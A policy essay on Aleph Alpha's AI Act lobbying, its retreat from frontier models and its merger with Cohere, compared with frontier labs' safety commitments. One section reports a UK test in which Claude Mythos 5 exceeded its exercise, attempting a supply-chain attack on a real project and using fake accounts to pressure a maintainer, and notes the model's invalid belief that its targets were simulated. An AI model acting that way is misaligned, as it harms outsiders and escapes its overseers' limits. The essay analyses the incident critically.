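Corporate Europe Observatory is a campaign group and chose examples that suited its case, but the companies' own words are clear enough. In October, Microsoft asked for rules that covered only the most capable models, which would have spared Aleph Alpha. Google wanted the negotiators to reject the stricter tier altogether. If either company had wanted to burden its smaller rivals, it would have asked for heavy obligations on everyone.

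The same papers support Andrulis's point about armies of lawyers. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its preferred wording for dozens of articles, something Aleph Alpha could hardly have produced. Large companies do have an advantage in dealing with complicated law, but here they used it to get less regulation.

### The lobbying dispute of 2023

Aleph Alpha also had the advantage of access to the German government. In April 2023 the economy ministry planned a video meeting on large AI models with ten major German companies and a few start-ups. The ministry's internal memo, *Roundtable zu großen KI-Modellen* (BMWK, 2023), suggested Aleph Alpha as one of the start-ups and advised making the ministry's commitment to AI publicly visible.

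Aleph Alpha had 12 high-level meetings with the German government from June to November 2023, including with Chancellor Olaf Scholz, economy minister Robert Habeck and digital minister Volker Wissing. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) published this count with its German counterpart LobbyControl and a French group in March 2024, one day before the European Parliament's final vote on the AI Act. In August 2023, Andrulis met the entire government as a guest at the cabinet's retreat in Meseberg. LobbyControl also obtained lobbying papers in which the company insisted that the law should regulate applications and not models, according to a longer article by Corporate Europe Observatory (2024).

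In November the German government took the same position. Negotiations had stalled on the 10th because France, Germany and Italy refused to accept tighter rules for foundation models. About a week later Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) reported on a joint paper in which the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards describing each model's capabilities and limits, and a governance body could check them. There would be no sanctions at first. The governments would consider them only after systematic breaches and a proper analysis of those breaches, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). A European Parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war".

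The governments wanted the codes to cover small providers too. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, they feared that customers would trust the smaller European companies less if only the large, mainly American ones had to follow a code. They therefore saw being bound by rules as a competitive advantage, while Andrulis had presented it as a disadvantage. Both effects can exist, and a light code with no fines would have given European firms that trust with little burden. It would also have been just as light for OpenAI and Google.

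LobbyControl's Felix Duffy said that privileged access for Aleph Alpha "led to a watering down of the rules". There is strong evidence that the company had this access, but weaker evidence that it changed the government's mind, mainly the order of events and the similarity between the company's papers and the government's position. Microsoft had made the same argument in March, and the economy ministry was already worried in April that Germany would become dependent on American models. France led the opposition to the rules, and its former digital minister Cédric O lobbied for Mistral there. Aleph Alpha probably strengthened a view that many in Berlin already held.

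Aleph Alpha declared very little spending on lobbying. It joined the Bundestag's public register of lobbyists on 17 August 2023. Its first entry, the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags Aleph Alpha GmbH* (2023), lists 51 to 60 people employed in lobbying, which was about the size of the whole company and presumably a mistake. A later version, the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags Aleph Alpha GmbH* (2025), puts spending for 2023 at between €30,001 and €40,000 and the work at 0.35 of a full-time post. By 2025 the figures had risen to between €50,001 and €60,000 and half a post, according to the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags Aleph Alpha GmbH* (2026).

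For comparison, Corporate Europe Observatory put the technology industry's yearly spending on lobbying the EU at €113 million. Aleph Alpha reported the German figures itself, and they exclude spending by its trade associations. Even so, money seems to have had little to do with the company's access. Ministers wanted a German AI champion, and Aleph Alpha was the only obvious candidate.

Aleph Alpha does not appear to have answered the watchdogs directly. The closest it came to a reply was a statement three months before their report, four days after the political agreement of 8 December. In it, Aleph Alpha (2023) welcomed the compromise and said it had "always advocated a moderate regulatory approach". It still worried that undefined legal terms would hurt smaller providers, but promised to implement the law in an exemplary manner. In the register, the company says it lobbies to convey the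 view of practitioners.

The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The final law dropped the checks on fundamental rights that Parliament had proposed for foundation models, but it kept binding duties and added the stricter tier. "The current version of the AI Act is fine," said Andrulis, quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, and he credited "a lot of work" with the late improvements. MLex's *EU’s AI Act is 'not horrible,' Aleph Alpha CEO says* reports that he called earlier drafts "much worse".

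Clearer rules would have addressed Andrulis's complaint about vagueness better than fewer rules. The deadlock of November 2023 prolonged the uncertainty that he blamed for higher costs, and a code of conduct that might carry sanctions later would not have ended that uncertainty. When the EU produced a detailed Code of Practice in 2025, Aleph Alpha praised it for creating legal certainty and for placing lighter demands on small providers.

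### Why Aleph Alpha left the race

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, according to MLex's *Aleph Alpha signs EU’s code of practice for AI models* (2025). Aleph Alpha had stopped competing to build the largest models almost a year earlier, so the duties themselves cannot have made it stop. But Andrulis had argued that expected rules do harm before they take effect, so the dates alone do not refute him.

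Andrulis's own explanation weakens the argument more. "The world changed," he told Bergen in September 2024. He said a few rich companies had come to dominate the field, and competing for computing power had become so expensive that a European language model no longer justified the investment. He did not name the AI Act as a reason. Others close to the company blamed slow decisions and the pressure of being a national champion. German media had reported product delays, customer complaints and departures of senior staff.

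Aleph Alpha had projected €5.9 million in sales for 2023 and took in less than a fifth of that. Some customers may have hesitated because of the coming law, as Andrulis had warned, but he gave no example of a contract lost or made more expensive as a result. By September 2024, after the AI Act had been adopted, the company was booking around €20 million in annual recurring revenue.

Investors do not seem to have been very worried about regulation either. Aleph Alpha announced its large funding round in November 2023, when nobody knew what the rules for foundation models would be. Much of the money was not equity, but the company had also turned down an offer from the American chipmaker Intel, according to people familiar with the plans. Mistral, which faced the same law, raised €385 million a month later, was valued at $6 billion the following June and kept releasing new models, while Aleph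 Alpha made no notable update to Luminous. Several prominent AI start-ups in the United States, which had no comparable law, also gave up their ambitious plans in this period, after their founders took jobs at Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

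## Which rules did Aleph Alpha accept, and how did its position differ from the frontier labs'?

In autumn 2023, Aleph Alpha urged the German government to regulate applications rather than models, but it also signed a proposal that would have imposed many requirements on models.

### The joint statement of October 2023

Spain then chaired the Council of the EU, where member governments negotiate, and had suggested three sets of rules. All foundation models would have to meet transparency requirements. "Very capable" models, identified by their training compute, would face further requirements, and so would systems with very large numbers of users.

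Aleph Alpha, the AI companies Lengoo and Nyonic, and an industry association replied on 24 October in the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). The signatories accepted tiers but rejected compute as the way to define them. They wrote that the number of operations used in training "has no impact on the potential risk" of a model and does not correlate with its capability. They also expected that any fixed threshold would need constant updating and would be easy to get around.

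The point about updating is good, because engineers keep getting more out of the same compute, so a fixed threshold lets through stronger models every year. But the claim that compute and capability are unrelated is wrong. Companies spend billions on training runs because larger runs have produced better models, and a year later Andrulis himself named the cost of computing power as a reason for leaving the race. The signatories also conceded that very capable models can pose increased risks, so their main disagreement with the Spanish proposal was about how to recognise such models.

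They proposed to sort models by openness instead. Every developer would document its model, training data, test results and known risks, and would do its own red-teaming using a method that the EU's new AI Office would develop with industry. A developer that published the model, the risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties. One that kept its model closed would have to give access to outside red-teamers, vetted by the AI Office, before launch and to independent auditors afterwards. It would also need a system for reducing risks, including systemic ones.

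The table compares this split with the compute threshold that lawmakers later adopted.

| Model | Weights published? | Above 10^25 operations? | Stricter duties by compute | Stricter duties by openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | no | yes, by outside estimates | yes | yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | yes | yes | yes | no, if well documented |
| Luminous (Aleph Alpha) | no | no | no | yes |
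| Kolibri (Aleph Alpha) | yes | no | no | no, if well documented |

The split would have hit OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but also Aleph Alpha's own main product and any start-up that kept its model secret. It contained no exemption for small companies, although Andrulis had complained in May about duties that ignored a provider's size. Aleph Alpha may already have been planning to publish its models, as it did from 2024. It may also have counted on an exception that let "open" developers hold back business secrets. The signatories did not limit this exception, and on a generous reading almost any company could have qualified.

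Openness helps outsiders find a model's faults, but it is a poor measure of danger. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer can't recall the copies. The proposal would have required outside red-teaming for a closed model that translates manuals, but not for a published model that could help design a biological weapon.

Aleph Alpha also had a commercial reason to dislike a compute threshold. It was about to announce its large funding round and still hoped to build models that might have exceeded it.

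Five weeks later the German AI Association (2023), of which Aleph Alpha is now a member, also rejected compute tiers and asked lawmakers to focus on applications. But many of its more than 400 members build on other companies' models, so it also wanted a clear list of minimum duties for model developers. It warned that customers who lack documentation can't judge their own liability and may then prefer developers rich enough to promise to cover their legal costs, which would strengthen the largest suppliers. This is a good argument that light duties on model makers can help a company like Aleph Alpha.

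### From "not horrible" to a signature

In the headline of its press release, Aleph Alpha "moderately" welcomed the political agreement of December 2023. It liked that the law could adapt to technical progress, but warned that rules stricter than those elsewhere would be "a clear locational disadvantage". Seven weeks later, Andrulis called the law "not horrible" but said that compliance costs would "weigh heavily" on the industry, according to MLex.

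On 29 July 2025, four days before the duties on general-purpose models took effect, Aleph Alpha announced that it had signed the Code of Practice. "Progress does not come from resisting rules, but from engaging with them," the company wrote. The AI Office had invited it to contribute to the drafting, and it praised the Code for enforcing duties through dialogue. The company's tone had changed more than its demands, since the Code partly addressed Andrulis's earlier complaints about vague terms and small firms having the same duties as large ones.

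Signing was voluntary, and Meta refused, but for a small provider signing was less work than refusing. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

By signing the Code, Aleph Alpha probably took on duties to fill in a documentation form and follow a copyright policy, but none to test for catastrophic risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is relevant only to providers with a model in the systemic-risk tier, and Aleph Alpha has no such model. A provider without one may apply the third chapter voluntarily, but must then name the models it will cover.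 Aleph Alpha named none in its announcement.

A year later, the company listed its remaining aims in the Bundestag's register of lobbyists. According to the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), it wants governments to implement the AI Act with little bureaucracy and the same rules in every member state, and to make clear which authorities will supervise it. It also wants copyright law to leave room for new technology. A fourth aim concerns data protection, but the company seems to have pasted in its text about the AI Act by mistake. None of the aims deals with testing models for serious dangers.

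Aleph Alpha had thus accepted binding duties on model makers, provided the duties were light and clear. It no longer publicly criticizes the compute threshold, which now exempts its models from the strictest duties.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Aleph Alpha was present in the international debate about catastrophic risk. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists it among the confirmed attendees of the Bletchley summit on the dangers of frontier AI, which began eight days after the joint statement.

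At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made more demanding commitments. They promised to publish frameworks for measuring severe risks, to define which risks would be intolerable, and to "not develop or deploy" a model at all if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and Mistral among the signatories, but not Aleph Alpha. Aleph Alpha is also not among the participants listed in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), or the four companies that MLex (2025) reported as joining the signatories the following February.

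It is unclear whether anyone asked Aleph Alpha to sign, so its absence may not have been a refusal. Four months after Seoul it stopped competing to build the largest models, and the promise would have had little practical effect on it. But Mistral signed, so a European company could make the promise without being one of the frontier labs.

### Which harm matters most

In May 2023, six days after Andrulis's hearing in the Bundestag, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Andrulis's main concerns were the disruption of work and dependence on foreign suppliers.

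Both rankings suited the people who made them. Warning that a product might end humanity also makes it sound powerful, and warning about American suppliers helps a German competitor sell its own products. What a company gives up is therefore better evidence of its beliefs than what it signs. In 2023 the frontier labs gave up little. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the US Senate to require licences for the most powerful models, while his company argued in Brussels for lighter obligations.

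Their conduct in 2026 is more convincing, though uneven. In August, OpenAI paused some model work because its coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that sixteen days later OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, at first only to businesses so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems.

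In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

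The AI Futures Project, a research group that studies the pace of AI, was less impressed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, on the group's blog, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk really low would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate that agreement.

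Like Andrulis, Amodei considers it infeasible to stop AI development. He also thinks stopping would be undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he concludes that companies and governments should slow down, whereas Andrulis told the Bundestag that "we" could not slow it. Andrulis was right about Aleph Alpha, which had no lead to give up. A frontier lab can at least slow its own development, but OpenAI and Anthropic have financial reasons not to, because both are preparing to sell shares to the public.

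### Does the danger come from the model or from its use?

Aleph Alpha's preference for regulating applications, which even OpenAI once shared, works well for many harms. A model that is harmless when summarising meeting notes may do serious harm when ranking job applicants, so it makes sense to put most duties on the hiring use.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran into a case that this approach handles badly. It had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst run it tried to plant malicious code in software that other people would install, which is known as a supply-chain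 attack. It submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

Nobody had told the model to attack outsiders. It was being used in a legitimate safety test, and a law that classifies AI by application would have no reason to treat that use as dangerous.

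*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Results were similar for other companies' models but most pronounced in Mythos 5.

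Part of the danger came from the conditions of use. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its general-release models. AISI concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves. But according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic also supplies Mythos 5 without those safeguards to the organisations it invites to use the model for cyber defence.

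A ministry can only take the right precautions if it knows what a model might do, and if even the specialists at AISI were surprised, a ministry will rarely be able to find out for itself. This is a strong reason to test the most capable models before anyone uses them, but a much weaker reason to require the same of Kolibri, which is far less capable.

The case also poses a problem for Andrulis's principle that humans bear the responsibility. AISI was clearly responsible for its own test. It has since searched about 40,000 old test records for similar behaviour it might have missed, and is now building real-time monitoring.

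### What counts as evidence of safety

Aleph Alpha offered documentation and tools that trace an answer to its sources. The frontier labs look for the worst a model can do and then try to show that their safeguards prevent it. For example, OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach this level and that the company strengthened its protections as a result. A list of training data or a highlighted source passage would hardly have revealed such a capability.

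But Aleph Alpha had a fair objection to the labs' method. In the joint statement, it and its co-signatories wrote that nobody yet knew how to evaluate foundation models properly, mainly because developers disclosed so little. OpenAI and Anthropic run many of the tests on their own closed models, and both profit from a good result. By contrast, any researcher can download Kolibri and try to provoke unsafe behavior.

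Anthropic has moved some way towards meeting this objection. It now gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Amodei wants legislation to include such evaluators along with testing and audits. This is close to what the joint statement demanded of closed models in 2023.

Even thorough tests leave doubt, because an evaluator may dismiss an attack as part of a game if the model decided that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend still counting such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, since the model's reasons for believing in a simulation may be invalid.

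### Whom the law should bind

Altman's licences would have applied only to the most powerful models. Amodei's proposals of November 2026 also concern the frontier, and add "speed limits" to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Aleph Alpha wanted binding rules for businesses that use AI for high-risk purposes and, in the joint statement, for developers of closed models.

Each company favoured rules that would burden its competitors. Licences can keep newcomers away from the frontier, and extra duties for closed models would have favoured companies willing to publish theirs. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for Amodei's speed limits, which would restrict Anthropic before almost any other company. But they would also hold back its closest rivals, so Anthropic might lose little by them.

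None of the American proposals would have burdened Aleph Alpha much. So its dispute with the frontier labs was more about whether Europe should write rules for dangers nobody had yet observed in 2023 than about the company's own duties.

### Dependence and Cohere

When Andrulis warned about operational sovereignty in 2023, he had no example of a foreign supplier cutting off a European customer. Stronger support for his warning came in June 2026, when the US government moved to restrict foreign access to Mythos. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, said in Nolan's *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (2026) that "you can absolutely just have access revoked."

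It does not show that ordinary services are in danger. Anthropic offers Mythos by invitation, so few European offices can have relied on it, and Nolan names no organisation whose work stopped. A European model like Kolibri would not have filled the gap either. It can keep a ministry's document search running if Washington cuts off an American supplier, but it can't match Mythos at finding security flaws in the ministry's computers. *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) cites the political scientist Anton Leicht, who thinks that middle powers' safety from AI-powered threats depends on access to the best foreign defences.

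Catastrophic risk and dependence are thus harder to separate than Andrulis's ranking implied. As the strongest models become more dangerous, governments have more reason to keep them from foreigners, and countries without such models have more to fear from people who misuse them.

Cohere, which is to absorb Aleph Alpha, takes a position between the two camps. It signed both the Seoul commitments and the Code of Practice. But when Gomez welcomed the commitments in 2024, he named disinformation, data security and bias among the most pressing concerns. He added that it was essential to consider all possible risks while prioritising the most likely, a view close to Andrulis's.

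Gomez is more modest about sovereignty than Aleph Alpha once was. He thinks few countries can own every part of an AI system, from chips to models. He wants democracies to share capacity and back a small number of "champions", which would include Cohere. The Schwarz Group has committed $600 million to Cohere, and the merged firm will be worth around $20 billion. A ministry in Stuttgart that bought from Aleph Alpha because the company was German will have a supplier with a Canadian chief executive. Cohere (2026) promises "governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty" to reassure such customers.

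Cohere's technical answer is stronger than its corporate one. It installs models in the customer's own data centre, where it has no remote access and can't end the service. This protects a hospital that fears a decision in Washington could cut off its model. But Cohere also couldn't switch the model off if it turned out to be dangerous, whereas a company that runs its model on its own servers can. The trade-off is good for a hospital that uses a model to summarise records, but it would be much worse for a model that could attack other people's software unasked, as Mythos 5 did.
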